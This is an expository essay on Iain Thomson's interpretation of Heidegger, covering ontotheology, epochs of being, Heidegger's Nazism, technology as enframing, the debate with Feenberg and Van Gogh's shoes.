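# Iain Thomson on Heidegger, Ontotheology and Technology

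## What is ontotheology, and why does Thomson put it at the centre of Heidegger's thought?

Iain Thomson is a philosopher at the University of New Mexico who writes mainly on the later work of Martin Heidegger (1889–1976). Thomson argues that Heidegger's critique of modern technology belongs to a theory about the history of metaphysics and makes little sense outside it. Heidegger called the structure he found in that history "ontotheology". Thomson first set out this reading in an article, *Ontotheology?* (2000), which he reworked as the opening chapter of *Heidegger on Ontotheology* (2005). The book applies the reading to technology, the university and Heidegger's Nazism. *Heidegger, Art, and Postmodernity* (2011) turns to art and to what might follow the modern age, and *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025) extends the argument to genetic engineering and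 artificial intelligence.

In the 2011 book Thomson calls ontotheology a "skeleton key" to Heidegger's later writings. They cover poetry, machines, universities and the early Greeks, in notoriously difficult prose. Thomson thinks they share the aim of helping people recognize and get beyond the ontotheology of the present age, which Heidegger traced to Nietzsche. He warns that readers who miss that background will easily find the later views arbitrary.

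### Being, entities and Dasein

An entity is anything that is, such as a stone, a debt, a person or a god. Being is what it is for any of these to be. Heidegger insists that being is not itself an entity. Someone who says that the stone is heavy or that the debt is due already has some grasp of being, usually without having thought about it.

Dasein is Heidegger's word for the kind of being that we are, one to whom a world is open and matters. In *Being and Time* (1927) he studied Dasein to find out what being means in general. Dasein is the entity that understands being, so analysing how it does so should help to answer that question. He never finished the book, and he went on revising his ideas for another fifty years.

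According to Thomson, the decisive change in Heidegger's thought concerns history. In *Being and Time*, Heidegger expected to dig beneath the philosophical tradition and find one meaning of being that underlies every age. He later held that there is no such meaning, because people's most basic sense of what is real changes over time.

### One question, two answers

Kant coined the word "ontotheology" for attempts to prove God's existence from concepts alone, as in Anselm's ontological argument. Heidegger uses it much more broadly. In 1940 he defined metaphysics as "the truth of the totality of entities as such", and Thomson builds his explanation on the two halves of that phrase.

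A metaphysician who asks "What is an entity?" may be asking about entities as such, meaning what all entities have in common that makes them entities. This search, which continues until it reaches something so basic that nothing lies beneath it, is ontology. The same question can also be about the totality of entities, in which case the metaphysician wants to know which entity is the highest and in what way it exists. This involves trying to take in everything at once, as if from outside, and to find the source that accounts for it. Heidegger calls this theology, though the source need not be a god. Kant counts as a theologian in this sense when he makes the subject the condition of there being any objects, and so does Hegel with his absolute. Thomson therefore complains that most people who use the word reduce it to one of its cases, God as the first cause.

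Thomson once explained ontotheology to his teenage cousins by comparing reality to a beach ball, which ontotheology tries to grasp from the inside and the outside at the same time. Lee Braver, reviewing *Heidegger, Art, and Postmodernity*, gives an example of how an idea of what being is leads directly to an idea of which things rank highest. If to be is to be unchanging, as Braver says it was in ancient Greece, then Plato's Forms, which never change, are the most real things there are, and everything else owes them its existence and character.

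An account of the core gives an age its basic concepts, its sense of what anything is, while an account of the whole gives it a standard of legitimacy, a reason why things are as they are and why some matter more than others. Thomson claims that the most successful metaphysical systems combine the two accounts and so keep an age's understanding of reality stable.

Heidegger then asks what the ground itself rests on. Either something beyond it supports it, or it supports itself. The metaphysical tradition chose the second option, but Heidegger thought this never quite worked. The great systems supplied only the *appearance* of a ground, which was solid enough to last for centuries but not forever. His own answer is a version of the first option. He calls it "being as such", a source of meaning that informs every understanding of being but is never exhausted by any of them. It makes the successive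 systems possible without serving as their foundation.

### From Miletus to Aristotle

Heidegger gives a historical explanation for why metaphysics took this double form. He says the earliest Greek philosophers were looking for a first ground of things and arrived at two candidates, a universal entity and a supreme one. He also noticed that the Greek word *koinon*, used for the One that these thinkers sought among the Many, could mean either what the many things share or where they come from.

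Heidegger does not say whom he has in mind, so Thomson supplies the names. Thales of Miletus is the "proto-ontologist" because he held that water is the one element, which all things have in common. His student Anaximander is the first theologian in Heidegger's sense because he held that everything issues from the *apeiron*, the limitless. This is a reasonable guess at Heidegger's meaning, but the division is a little too neat, since Thales' water could just as well be what everything comes from.

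Plato brought the two together in a single doctrine. The idea of a bed is both the universal that all beds share and the perfect pattern that each bed copies imperfectly. It therefore explains both what a bed is and how beds come to exist. Plato gave priority to the "what", since he thought no bed could exist without the idea, while the idea could exist without beds. Aristotle reversed the order, arguing that we can discover what a thing is only if we are aware that it exists. He also made Plato's implicit distinction explicit, separating the individual thing that exists from the kind of thing it is. Medieval philosophers adopted this as the distinction between existence and essence, and through them it shaped the rest of the tradition.

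It remains unclear whether the split *had* to happen, which Thomson regards as one of the deepest problems in Heidegger's account. If it did, we can't escape ontotheology. Around 1941 Heidegger suggested that the way things show themselves already contains a difference between their emerging and their lasting, but he broke off without explaining this. Thomson illustrates the difference with a time-lapse film of a flower. The film shows the plant burst up, open, close and wither, but to someone standing in front of it, the flower is simply there. People easily mistake something that lasts a while for something permanent, and can then treat it as a foundation.

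But on Heidegger's reading, Heraclitus thought of being as emergence (*physis*) and Parmenides thought of it as disclosure (*alētheia*), and neither made it a ground. Thomson concludes that ontotheology was one possible response to how things showed themselves, and that others remain open. The evidence is thin, consisting of a few fragments read in Heidegger's unusual way. But Thomson only needs to show that an alternative is possible, and the fragments may be enough for that.

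### Three theses and five epochs

"Metaphysics grounds an age," Heidegger wrote. Thomson finds three separate theses in the remark.

- **Ontological holism.** Everything is, in some sense. A change in what people take "is" to mean will therefore change how they understand everything, themselves included.
- **Ontological historicity.** Humanity's basic sense of reality changes with time.
- **Ontological epochality.** In the West those changes have settled into a few distinct and fairly unified periods.

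A reader could accept the second and reject the third, arguing that conceptions of reality change continuously and unevenly rather than in distinct epochs. Thomson's case for distinct epochs rests on ontotheology. The Greek *epochē* means a holding back, and in Heidegger's image each ontotheology holds back the flood of historical change for a while. Most of the deep change then happens between epochs, when an understanding of being that has been forming at the margins, for instance in works of art, quite suddenly becomes dominant. Thomson compares this to punctuated equilibrium, the view in evolutionary biology that species stay stable for long periods and change in bursts.

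Thomson counts five overlapping epochs: the pre-Socratic, the Platonic (or ancient), the medieval, the modern and the late-modern. The modern epoch is the age of "subjectivism", in which conscious subjects try to master a world of objects, and the late-modern is the age of "enframing", in which everything appears as a resource. The pre-Socratic epoch fits the scheme least well because, on Thomson's account, nobody had yet joined the two halves of ontotheology when it began. In the 2025 book he adds that the order of the epochs is contingent but not arbitrary, a view that separates Heidegger from Hegel, for whom history unfolds toward a goal. The account covers only the West, a limit Thomson defends as a cautious refusal to extend the results of reading Western metaphysics to traditions with other roots.

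Fitting two and a half thousand years of philosophy into one formula is bound to look like a gross simplification, especially since Heidegger declared that "all great thinkers think the same". Thomson replies that sameness is weaker than identity, so two systems can share the structure of double grounding and differ in everything they put into it. This answers the complaint that Heidegger flattens the differences between philosophers. It also makes the thesis harder to test, since a category broad enough to include both Aristotle's first cause and Nietzsche's eternal return may include nearly anything.

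### Do philosophers really make history?

Materialists have a different worry, that if metaphysics grounds an age, then ideas seem to drive history, while trade, technology and class merely follow. Thomson replies in a note to *Post/Modernity?* (2021) that this is not idealism, because metaphysicians do not invent their ontotheologies. They put into words the deepest insights already emerging around them, in art and poetry as well as in economics, biology and chemistry. His main example is Nietzsche, who, he says, came to see reality as competing forces by generalizing from Darwin's biology, Adam Smith's economics and the chemistry of his day.

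The reply rebuts the crude view that a philosopher invents an idea and an age adopts it, but it does not show that metaphysics has any influence of its own. If markets and laboratories were already teaching people to see the world as competing forces, a materialist can say that Nietzsche simply described this very well. Thomson does argue that metaphysics also gathers scattered insights into one account, stabilizes that account and spreads it until it becomes common sense. Establishing this influence would take a good deal of intellectual and social history. Thomson is not really looking for causes, however. He agrees with Hubert Dreyfus, an influential American interpreter of Heidegger, that it makes no sense to seek a cause for changes this deep and that one can only try to get free of them by recounting their history. This will not satisfy anyone who wants to know why one epoch gave way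 to another.

### Fundamental ontology and Heidegger's Nazism

Heidegger became the first Nazi rector of Freiburg University in 1933 and held the post into 1934. Thomson writes in *Heidegger and the Politics of the University*, the third chapter of the 2005 book, that his tenure helped the regime look intellectually respectable early on. Thomson asks what in Heidegger's philosophy led him to support the Nazis, and his answer depends on the idea Heidegger later gave up.

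*Being and Time* was meant to prepare a "fundamental ontology", which Thomson understands as a substantive account of the meaning of being, valid for every period of history. Each science relies on some prior conception of what its objects are. A philosopher who possessed the ontology beneath the sciences could explain what they all rested on, reunite a university that had split into specialisms and, through the university, give direction to the nation. Thomson sees this ambition in Heidegger's address as rector and takes it to be the main philosophical motive for his politics. Thomson thinks that by about 1937 Heidegger had concluded that no such ontology underlies history. He infers that Heidegger gave up the motive along with the ontology, and that critics who follow Jürgen Habermas in dismissing the later philosophy as politically tainted have therefore misunderstood how it relates to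 the politics.

This exonerates Heidegger less than it may seem to, since someone can lose the philosophical reason for a political commitment and still keep the commitment, or keep other reasons for it. Thomson argues, against Otto Pöggeler and Jacques Derrida, that Heidegger never gave up his plan to reform the university and kept refining it after 1933.

Daniel Dahlstrom, in his review of *Heidegger on Ontotheology*, finds it "highly credible" that the mistake behind Heidegger's politics came out of the project of *Being and Time*, but he doubts the details. *Being and Time* already describes Dasein as thoroughly historical, which is hard to reconcile with a search for something beyond history. Thomson could answer that the two are compatible, since our existence may be historical while the meaning of being stays fixed, and that Heidegger later changed his mind only about the second point.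 But Dahlstrom also points out that in 1936 Heidegger named the historical character of existence as the basis of his political engagement. If Heidegger was right about himself, giving up a timeless ontology would not have removed that basis.

Dahlstrom also complains that Thomson relies heavily on fundamental ontology without saying exactly what it was. Thomson holds that Heidegger needed most of the following decade to work that out, which makes it hard to say what Heidegger was committed to in 1927 or 1933. In *Being and Time* the term often refers only to the analysis of Dasein, which Heidegger repeatedly describes as provisional, a preparation for the question of being, and so a poor basis for claiming authority over a university.

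The last objection is to Heidegger's later philosophy itself. Heidegger says that every understanding of being belongs to its epoch, yet he applies the notions of an epoch, of a destiny of being and of being's withdrawal to all of them alike. Dahlstrom thinks that Thomson lets him off "far too easily" on this point. Braver sees the same tension, since Heidegger made historicity a permanent feature of all Dasein in *Being and Time* and still attributes a single structure of truth to people in every period in his later work. Thomson's best defence probably rests on the word "substantive". Saying that each age has some ontotheology describes a form that the ages share without specifying what being means. This defence works reasonably well for the notion of an epoch but less well for the withdrawal of being, because saying that being as such exceeds every age's grasp already makes a claim about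 being that applies to every age.

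## Why does Thomson think we treat everything, ourselves included, as a resource?

Thomson's explanation covers some 250 years of philosophy, from Descartes to Nietzsche. Over that period, people go from thinking of themselves as minds facing a world of objects to seeing everything, themselves included, as nothing but competing forces.

### Descartes, Kant and Nietzsche

René Descartes argued in the seventeenth century that we can doubt whether anything exists outside the mind but cannot doubt that we are thinking. Thomson thinks this split reality into a subject that is certain of itself and "external" objects. Newton then described nature as measurable quantities of force, which left objects with no value except what subjects gave them.

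Heidegger complained in *Being and Time* that this misdescribes ordinary experience. Someone typing rarely notices the keyboard as an object separate from their mind, because it is part of what they are doing. But the description can become true if people believe it. People who think they stand apart from a valueless world try to master it, and the world comes to look more and more as Descartes described it. Thomson thinks this outlook, subjectivism, has led to political freedoms and scientific discoveries as well as environmental devastation.

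Kant worked out what follows if the subject is the foundation of everything else. In morality, what is right depends on what rational subjects can will without contradicting themselves. In politics, each person may have as much freedom as is compatible with the same freedom for everyone else. Art becomes a relation between subjects and the objects they make and look at. None of this needs God's authority, so in Nietzsche's terms Kant has killed God. Thomson thinks Nietzsche was mocking Kant with the "pale criminal" in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, a murderer who disguises his crime as a theft. Kant put human reason in God's place and stole the Christian values, as if they could survive the change. Nietzsche concluded that nothing outside the human world supports its values any longer.

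### Forces without a goal

Heidegger found the two halves of the present age's ontotheology in Nietzsche's doctrines of the will to power and the eternal recurrence.

The ontological half is the will to power, the idea that everything is at bottom a struggle between forces, which no side ever wins for good and which in the end produces only more struggle. Thomson's examples are the struggle between lion and gazelle, which drives the arms race of evolution, and the competition between supply and demand, which drives economic growth.

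Eternal recurrence is the theological half, which describes the universe as it would look from outside. Everything that happens has happened before and will happen again.

Each doctrine rules out a possibility that the other leaves open. If there were only the will to power, the struggle might still be heading toward an end state, such as a perfect species or a final balance. Recurrence rules this out because a circle has no last point. But with recurrence alone, the things that recur could still have natures and purposes of their own. Together, the doctrines leave only forces combining and breaking apart "without any purpose or goal" (Thomson's phrase, quoted by Dahlstrom) beyond their own increase.

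Treating things as resources is a further step. If an oak is only a temporary arrangement of forces, it makes little sense to talk of doing it justice, and people ask instead how much they can get out of it. Nietzsche hoped people would respond to the death of God by giving the world new values. Braver explains that Heidegger thought this the worst form of nihilism because it makes all meaning depend on human willing, and willing with nothing to guide it ends in optimizing for its own sake.

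Thomson claims only that the Nietzschean view "increasingly" leads people to see resources everywhere, which is a claim about historical influence and not a logical deduction. Plenty of Buddhists also believe that things are passing arrangements, but they conclude that people should stop grasping at them.

### Subjectivism squared

Descartes' subject was not treated as a resource, because it was the one doing the mastering. Thomson thinks this changes in the late-modern age, when people turn the techniques they developed for controlling objects on themselves. The result is enframing, or "subjectivism squared". The drive to control gets stronger because it now extends to people as well as objects. But it also loses its point, because there is no longer a master, separate from the resources, whom the control is meant to serve.

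According to Thomson, Heidegger first saw this in Nazi eugenics. In *The Age of the World Picture* (1938), Heidegger wrote of humanity's "unlimited power for calculating, planning, and breeding" all things. "Breeding" was a pointed word in Germany that year, when the Nazis were treating human beings as stock to improve or destroy. Thomson thinks this was metaphysically new as well as horrifying, because the subject, the foundation of the modern order, had become one more object to control. He adds that Heidegger consistently rejected the reduction of people to their biology and had hoped, "vainly, and even megalomaniacally", to remake Nazism in his own philosophical image. The diagnosis was also convenient for Heidegger, because it made the crimes of a regime he had supported a symptom of something that had been going on since Descartes.

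It also isn't obvious that the Nazis were the first to treat people as resources. Thomson mentions that eugenics was widely popular in the United States before the war, and slaveholders treated people as resources thousands of years before Descartes. He could answer that slaveholders exempted themselves, whereas under enframing everyone is treated as a resource. By that standard Nazi eugenics is an awkward first case, because the Nazis considered themselves the superior race, although they also interfered in the marriages and births of the people they favoured.

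Everyday life provides better examples of people treating themselves as a resource. Thomson (2000), in *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology*, lists cosmetic, psychopharmacological, genetic and cybernetic ways people now try to enhance themselves. Most of them do so willingly, and they are both the resource and the people managing it.

### The optimization imperative and the university

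Thomson calls the resulting drive to get the most for the least, in every part of life, the optimization imperative. A thrifty carpenter still wants a table, and needs only as much efficiency as making the table requires. Under the optimization imperative no such end sets a limit, and whatever people produce becomes material for further optimizing. Thomson says that the age has adopted the rule "You must because you can!", which reverses Kant's moral rule that people can do something because they must.

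Optimizing requires measurement, so quantities displace qualities. Heidegger wrote that "only what is calculable in advance counts as being", and Thomson connects this remark to the conversion of everything into digital information. He thinks most people don't notice this way of understanding things, just as fish don't notice water.

Thomson's most concrete example is education. Students who have absorbed the optimization imperative see a degree as a way to get the best-paid job for the least work. On that view, a student who hands in an essay written by AI gets the same result for less work. Thomson calls such cheating "not only predictable but perfectly rational". Better detection would make cheating riskier, but it wouldn't change the reasoning behind it.

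Thomson's alternative comes from Heidegger's reading of Plato on *paideia*, the Greek word for education that forms the whole person. In Plato's allegory, prisoners in a cave take the shadows on its wall for reality. One of them gets free, turns to see the fire that casts the shadows, climbs into the daylight and then returns to the others. Dahlstrom explains that Thomson models "ontological education" on the four steps of this story. For a student today, the shadows would be the things that enframing presents as mere resources, and getting free would begin with noticing that this is only one way of understanding them.

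The purpose of such an education is to develop each person's capacity for world-disclosure, or bringing out meaning in things in response to what they offer. Thomson's favourite example is Michelangelo, who, as Braver retells it, studied the veins and contours of a block of marble for weeks before releasing the *David* from it. In *Rethinking Education after Heidegger* (2016), Thomson contrasts this responsiveness with imposing a preconceived plan. He also argues that teachers teach it best by learning in public, so that students can see how it is done. Students would discover their particular abilities and use them on the problems of their generation, which Thomson thinks is what makes a life meaningful. A student who wanted that would have no reason to cheat, because cheating would skip the learning they came for.

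Thomson says that teaching students this purpose stops the cheating problem before it starts, which seems too hopeful. Students with debts will still need well-paid jobs, whatever they have been taught about the purpose of learning, and employers will still ask for degrees. Thomson has a better answer to the worry that developing people's capacities is just another form of optimization. Optimization looks for the most efficient way to supply what a person already wants, while this kind of education may change what the person wants. Still, a university that has to report measurable results would find it hard to preserve this difference.

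### The greatest danger and the happy enframer

Heidegger's "greatest danger" is that enframing could become permanent. Earlier ontotheologies each gave way when someone found what seemed a deeper foundation. Nietzsche's takes the absence of any foundation as its foundation, so it is hard to see what could undermine it in the same way.

Enframing also discredits its rivals in advance. Someone who thinks a forest has a meaning that no inventory could capture can expect to hear that this is romantic, unscientific or useless. Thomson fears a "double forgetting", in which people lose sight of their capacity for world-disclosure and then forget that they have lost anything. Nobody would have to force them. They could be so satisfied with the new possibilities for improving themselves that nothing seemed to be missing. (He adds that gene editing could make the loss literal.)

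This leads to what Thomson calls "the problem of the happy enframer". His current examples are techno-utopians, who think the cure for technology's problems is to optimize technology further. But an ordinary person could be healthy and well paid, manage her sleep, moods and friendships very skillfully, and enjoy doing it. It isn't obvious that anything would be wrong with her life.

Thomson's main answer to the happy enframer, who is content to treat everything as a resource, herself included, is that she has misunderstood what she is. He describes Heidegger's view as a form of perfectionism, the theory that a good life develops what is distinctive about human beings, and he thinks our distinctive capacity is world-disclosure. The happy enframer can ask why being distinctive should make a capacity good, since humans are also unusually good at holding grudges.

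Another answer, in Braver's summary of Heidegger, is that only something that does not come entirely from us, and that we cannot fully control, can give meaning to our lives. This is plausible for some of the things people care about most. Someone whose opinions we could adjust at will would hardly be a friend. But the happy enframer may have real friends, and may simply think of them as good for her.

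Thomson also borrows from Hubert Dreyfus's work on how people acquire skills. People improve by doing their best and feeling terrible when it goes badly and elated when it goes well, which is also how things come to matter to them. Removing all risk from life would therefore remove both the learning and the meaning. This is Thomson's most persuasive reply, because the happy enframer already wants to get better. But it only works against optimizers who seek comfort, since ambitious athletes optimize nearly everything they do and still suffer plenty.

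If the double forgetting is real, her contentment proves little, because people can't miss what they no longer know about. John Stuart Mill similarly argued that only those who know both the higher and the lower pleasures can judge between them. But if Thomson dismissed every satisfied optimizer this way, nothing they reported could count against his view, so he would need to hear from people who have lived both ways.

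So Thomson does not show that the happy enframer is badly off by her own standards. His case against letting enframing become *permanent* is stronger because it doesn't depend on settling that question. Anyone unsure whether a life of optimization lacks something has a reason to keep other ways of living available, since otherwise nobody could find out.

### Does enframing come from Nietzsche?

Thomson could be right about how people live now but wrong about the cause. Part of his evidence is Heidegger's interpretation of Nietzsche, which relies on *The Will to Power*, a book Nietzsche never finished. Editors, including his sister, compiled it from his notebooks after his collapse. Thomson grants that these notes are "significantly more problematic" than the published works, but replies that Heidegger also drew carefully on *The Gay Science*, *The Genealogy of Morals* and *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*.

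That is a fair reply about the two doctrines, since both appear in books Nietzsche published, but it helps less with the claim that they form a single metaphysical system. Thomson calls this system Nietzsche's "unthought", which Heidegger had to draw out of the texts. The essay *Martin Heidegger* gives a less flattering explanation. Heidegger was convinced that Nietzsche deserved philosophical attention only as a metaphysician, so he took both doctrines to be metaphysics, and the apparent conflict between them became the central problem of his interpretation. Thomson concedes that in the lectures of 1936–39 Heidegger wavered over which doctrine was the essence of Nietzsche's metaphysics, but he thinks this was because Heidegger was still working out his interpretation. He also says that Heidegger later recognized that Nietzsche's thought cannot be reduced to this system.

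Braver suggests seeing Heidegger's interpretations as creative rather than violent. Heidegger used Nietzsche to express his own insights, much as Picasso took Cézanne's work a step further. This is a good defence of Heidegger as a philosopher, but it makes him a less reliable source on what Nietzsche thought.

The causal claim might still be true. If metaphysicians only put into words what is already emerging around them, people in our age could understand everything as recurring forces even if Nietzsche did not. But then the evidence has to come from the age itself, and capitalism seems to explain much of it more simply.

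### Or from capitalism?

A company that pays more than its rivals for the same work tends to lose business, so its managers don't need any view about being to treat their staff as costs. Thomson's own examples fit this economic explanation well. He describes film and television studios that shrank their writing teams to increase profit, even though he thinks AI writes far worse than the best people do. The students who want the best-paid job for the least work are also responding sensibly to tuition fees and unequal wages.

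Thomson replies that capitalism is "itself an expression of the technological understanding of being". He thinks Marx could not get to the root of the problem because Marx adopted the modern divisions between subject and object and between fact and value. Marx also assumed that philosophy matters only if it changes the world directly, and Thomson sees that demand for immediate results as part of the same outlook.

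Thomson discusses a Marxist objection from Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher of technology who studied with Heidegger's former student Herbert Marcuse. Feenberg accuses Heidegger of fetishism, which in Marx's sense means treating something people have made as if it had purposes of its own. When machines take the skill out of a job, somebody chose to design them that way. Thomson answers that for Heidegger enframing is our "destiny" but not necessarily our "fate", so it could end. This addresses whether enframing is inevitable, but not who made the choices or who profited from them.

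Calling capitalism an expression of enframing also assumes what Thomson needs to show. Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, about a century before Nietzsche's main works, so a Marxist can again argue that markets came first.

Thomson's best evidence comes from cases where people optimized without seeking profit. Nazi eugenics had racial rather than commercial aims. The Soviet Union had abolished private capital, yet Thomson notes that it joined the United States in beating Germany at "total mobilization" and kept escalating after the war. Even Marcuse defined technocracy as a state in which efficiency overrides both profitability and the general welfare.

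These cases are a problem for anyone who thinks capitalism explains everything. They do less to support the Nietzschean explanation, because competition between states can have the same effect as competition between companies. A country that fails to get the most out of its people and land may lose the next war. To rule out competition as the cause, Thomson would need cases of optimization where nobody is competing, such as people who track their own sleep or count the books they read and never show anyone the results. His explanation looks strongest there, though a Marxist could still say these people learned the habit at work.

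## Is Heidegger's critique technophobic or fatalistic?

Feenberg's charge of fetishism is one part of a longer case against Heidegger in *Questioning Technology* (1999). As Thomson explains, Feenberg sorts theorists of technology by whether they think it is neutral and whether they think people can control where it leads. Instrumentalists believe both. Determinists agree that technology is neutral but think it develops by its own logic. Feenberg credits Heidegger with refuting both views by showing that technology changes the people who use it. But he classes Heidegger as a "substantivist", someone who thinks that technology carries values and that nobody can control it. Feenberg agrees that technology carries values, but he thinks people can change them by designing devices differently.

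Thomson criticized this reading in two articles in the journal *Inquiry* in 2000. Feenberg replied to both, and Thomson returned to the dispute in the second chapter of *Heidegger on Ontotheology*.

### Feenberg's three charges

Feenberg charges Heidegger with ahistoricism, for abstracting technology from the social struggles that shape it. His example is the contest between IBM's text commands and Macintosh's graphics. Text suited early computer users, most of whom were programmers, but graphics suited the wider public that came later. Once the contest was over, the finished machines showed no sign that anyone had made a choice. Feenberg thinks Heidegger missed such choices because he never looked at technology from the inside. Thomson admits that Heidegger had little experience with technology. He owned no television and wrote more than a hundred book-length manuscripts by hand.

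Thomson replies that enframing is historical because it belongs to one epoch. As with the charge of fetishism, this reply leaves out who designed what, and for whom. Dahlstrom accepts that "ahistorical" is the wrong word for Heidegger but doubts that the reply fully vindicates him, because Heidegger's thinking may still not be concrete enough for Feenberg's purposes. For example, a patients' group that wants a say in the design of a medical device would learn little from hearing that every available design belongs to the age of enframing.

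The charge of substantivism is that Heidegger treats technology as fate. In *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, Feenberg complains that in essentialist theories technology "rigidifies into destiny", which leaves reformers able to make only small adjustments at its edges. Heidegger did write that no statesman, commission or conference of industrialists could direct the history of the atomic age.

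Thomson answers that, on Heidegger's view, nobody can control how reality shows up for people, but they still have plenty of room to choose between devices. Heidegger also thought that the wish to control technology is part of the problem, because it grows more urgent as technology seems to slip out of control, and because the drive to master things led to enframing. Thomson therefore suspects that democratizing technology merely to gain control would be an attempt to turn resources back into modern subjects. He concedes that Heidegger's philosophy probably leaves no room for democratizing technology, but blames this on Heidegger's "excessively dim view of democracy" rather than on fatalism.

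Feenberg's remaining charge, one-dimensionalism, is that Heidegger judges all devices alike. Thomson partly concedes this, since Heidegger does think that a single ontotheology underlies the whole technological age. Thomson considers this harmless because it doesn't follow that all devices are equally bad or that people can use them in only one way. Heidegger even described a motorway interchange as a "thing" that can put people in touch with the meanings of their world. Marcuse, who was Feenberg's teacher, thought that working a machine teaches people to obey it, so Thomson concludes that Heidegger came closer to Feenberg's project than Marcuse did.

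The most damaging evidence for the charge is a 1949 lecture in which Heidegger said that mechanized agriculture was in essence the same as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Thomson defends Heidegger's remark about all great thinkers by distinguishing sameness from identity. That distinction can also be used here, to show that Heidegger did not have to regard the two as equally bad. But the comparison picks out what they share and passes over the murder, which reflects badly on the theory behind it.

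### Feenberg's replies

In *Constructivism and technology critique* (2000), Feenberg answered that nostalgia clouds Heidegger's work, whatever his followers say. He found in it the useful beginnings of a description of how people deal with technical things every day, but thought Heidegger had never applied this to technical systems himself.

Feenberg's second reply, *The ontic and the ontological in Heidegger's philosophy of technology* (2000), closed the exchange in *Inquiry*. It concerns the difference between ontic claims, which are about particular entities such as typewriters, and ontological claims, which are about being. Thomson had conceded that some of Heidegger's judgements about particular technologies were flawed, but he kept them separate from the ontological account. Feenberg grants Thomson several points but rejects this separation. He argues that the two levels are closely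 connected, at least where technology is concerned, and that Heidegger judged particular devices badly because his ontology was flawed.

Thomson's ontological holism implies that Heidegger's view of typewriters was influenced by his understanding of being. Thomson relies on this connection when it helps his case. He finds it remarkable that in 1942 Heidegger already saw the typewriter as a symptom of the change that became obvious only with word processing. If the ontology gets credit for that insight, it is hard to deny that it also deserves some blame for Heidegger's mistakes.

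Feenberg has since returned to the subject, and others still argue about it. Li and Hu (2025) describe one camp that studies particular technologies and another that accuses the first of neglecting ontology. They think the long dispute has achieved little.

### Three meanings of "the essence of technology"

Thomson thinks Feenberg misunderstands Heidegger's use of the word "essence". Since Plato, philosophers have mostly used it to mean what never changes in things of one kind. Heidegger treats it as a verb, for the way something unfolds or "remains in play" over time. Thomson suggests that this may put Heidegger closer to constructivists, who think societies shape what technology is, than to essentialists. He also points out that Feenberg ends his own book by calling for "a historical concept of essence".

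When Heidegger writes that the essence of technology "is nothing technological", he means in part that it isn't any particular device. Thomson compares this to how height is not high and treeness is not a tree. In positive terms, the essence of technology is the Nietzschean ontotheology behind enframing. Thomson thinks Heidegger also uses the phrase to mean being as such, the inexhaustible source of meaning.

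Hans Sluga criticizes the link with Nietzsche in *Martin Heidegger on metaphysics, technology, and education*, arguing that technology has no metaphysics. He argues that engineers want to solve immediate problems and have little patience with speculation. Animals also use tools and exploit resources, presumably without an ontotheology. And people value medicine and cars because they want to live longer and see more of the world, motives that he thinks don't depend on Nietzsche.

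Thomson could reply that he is explaining why people treat *everything* as a resource, which goes well beyond using tools or wanting to be healthy. Sluga's example of American evangelicals is harder to answer. They believe God gave them the world to use, so they have a creator and a purpose, which Nietzsche's universe lacks. Yet Sluga thinks they exploit the world just as readily. If people with different views of reality behave in the same way, we can't tell from their behaviour which view is responsible.

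Thomson also has to explain how the essence of technology can be both the view that things have no meaning of their own and the source of all their meaning. He borrows Heidegger's image of enframing as the photographic negative of a richer understanding of being. In both, nothing has a fixed and final essence. People under the influence of enframing take this to mean that things offer only what we can make of them. But things might also lack a final essence because they mean more than any one account can capture.

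This explains why Thomson calls technology both a danger and a promise. Giorgi Vachnadze, reviewing the 2025 book, connects the idea with a line from the poet Hölderlin that Heidegger liked to quote, "where there is danger some salvation grows there too". Vachnadze also reports that Thomson counts Nietzsche, along with Hölderlin and Van Gogh, among those whose work first showed a way beyond enframing. So on Thomson's reading, Nietzsche gave the present age its ontotheology and also helped show what might replace it.

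The image removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that the richer understanding is correct. A follower of Nietzsche could agree that things have no final essence and still say that people give them all their meaning. Thomson needs cases in which meaning seems to come from the thing itself, and he finds them in art.

### Van Gogh's shoes

Heidegger opposed what he called aesthetics, which treats a work of art as an object for producing experiences in a subject. Under enframing, art becomes a kind of stimulant or sedative. Braver's example is the pastel paint that prisons use on cell walls to calm inmates. If calm is all anyone wants from a painting, a more effective pill should replace it. Heidegger thought that great works make claims on the people who look at them, and so offer more than the effects people want from them.

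In *The Origin of the Work of Art*, an essay based on lectures of 1935–36, Heidegger describes a great work as a conflict between "world" and "earth". World is roughly what the work makes intelligible, and earth is what resists being understood. Braver explains that a work can fail by being so obscure that no interpretation holds together, or so clear that a paraphrase loses nothing important. A great work supports many interpretations and outlasts them all.

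Heidegger's example is a Van Gogh painting of a pair of worn shoes, in which Heidegger saw the life of a farm woman. The art historian Meyer Schapiro objected in 1968 that the shoes were probably Van Gogh's own. Thomson adds that farmers wore wooden clogs to work, which seems to weaken Heidegger's interpretation further. But Thomson thinks the argument about who owned the shoes misses the point. When he looks closely at the dark part of the shoes, he sees the figure of a farmer beginning to emerge from the brushstrokes without becoming quite definite. He takes this half-visible figure to be the farmer Heidegger was writing about.

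The painting therefore suggests more than the shoes it shows. Thomson connects this with what Heidegger called "the nothing", which Thomson explains in the 2025 book as whatever lies just beyond people's present understanding and reaches them only as hints. Artists respond to such hints, and Thomson thinks everyone does to some extent, because people have to make a life out of a culture that never fully settles what they should do with it.

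Braver calls Thomson's reading of the painting "highly original" but finds the book's photograph of the crucial detail rather murky. Thomson needs viewers to find that the painting guides and limits what they see in it, so that some interpretations fit better than others and none is complete, even if some viewers never see the farmer. Most people who have spent time with a good painting will recognize that experience. It counts against the idea that viewers simply invent the meaning, although a sceptic will say that people also see faces in clouds, and a psychologist could still explain the experience by the way brains process ambiguous shapes.

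Thomson uses "postmodern" to describe an understanding of being in which things have more meaning than any concept or use can capture. Braver calls it "ontological pluralism" and places it between two mistakes: the metaphysician's belief in one true account of reality, and the belief that any interpretation is as good as any other. Thomson also looks for it in popular art, including U2's album *Achtung Baby* and the comic book *Watchmen*.

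Braver mainly objects that this makes the postmodern age an exception in Heidegger's history. On this account, people in every earlier age mistook their understanding of being for the truth, and postmodern people finally "get it right". Braver compares this to the paradox of relativism, since the one right way to understand being is to know that there is no one right way. Thomson could again reply that he is describing only the form that understanding takes, but he would still have to say that postmodern people understand this better than anyone before them, which is closer to a story of progress than he probably wants.

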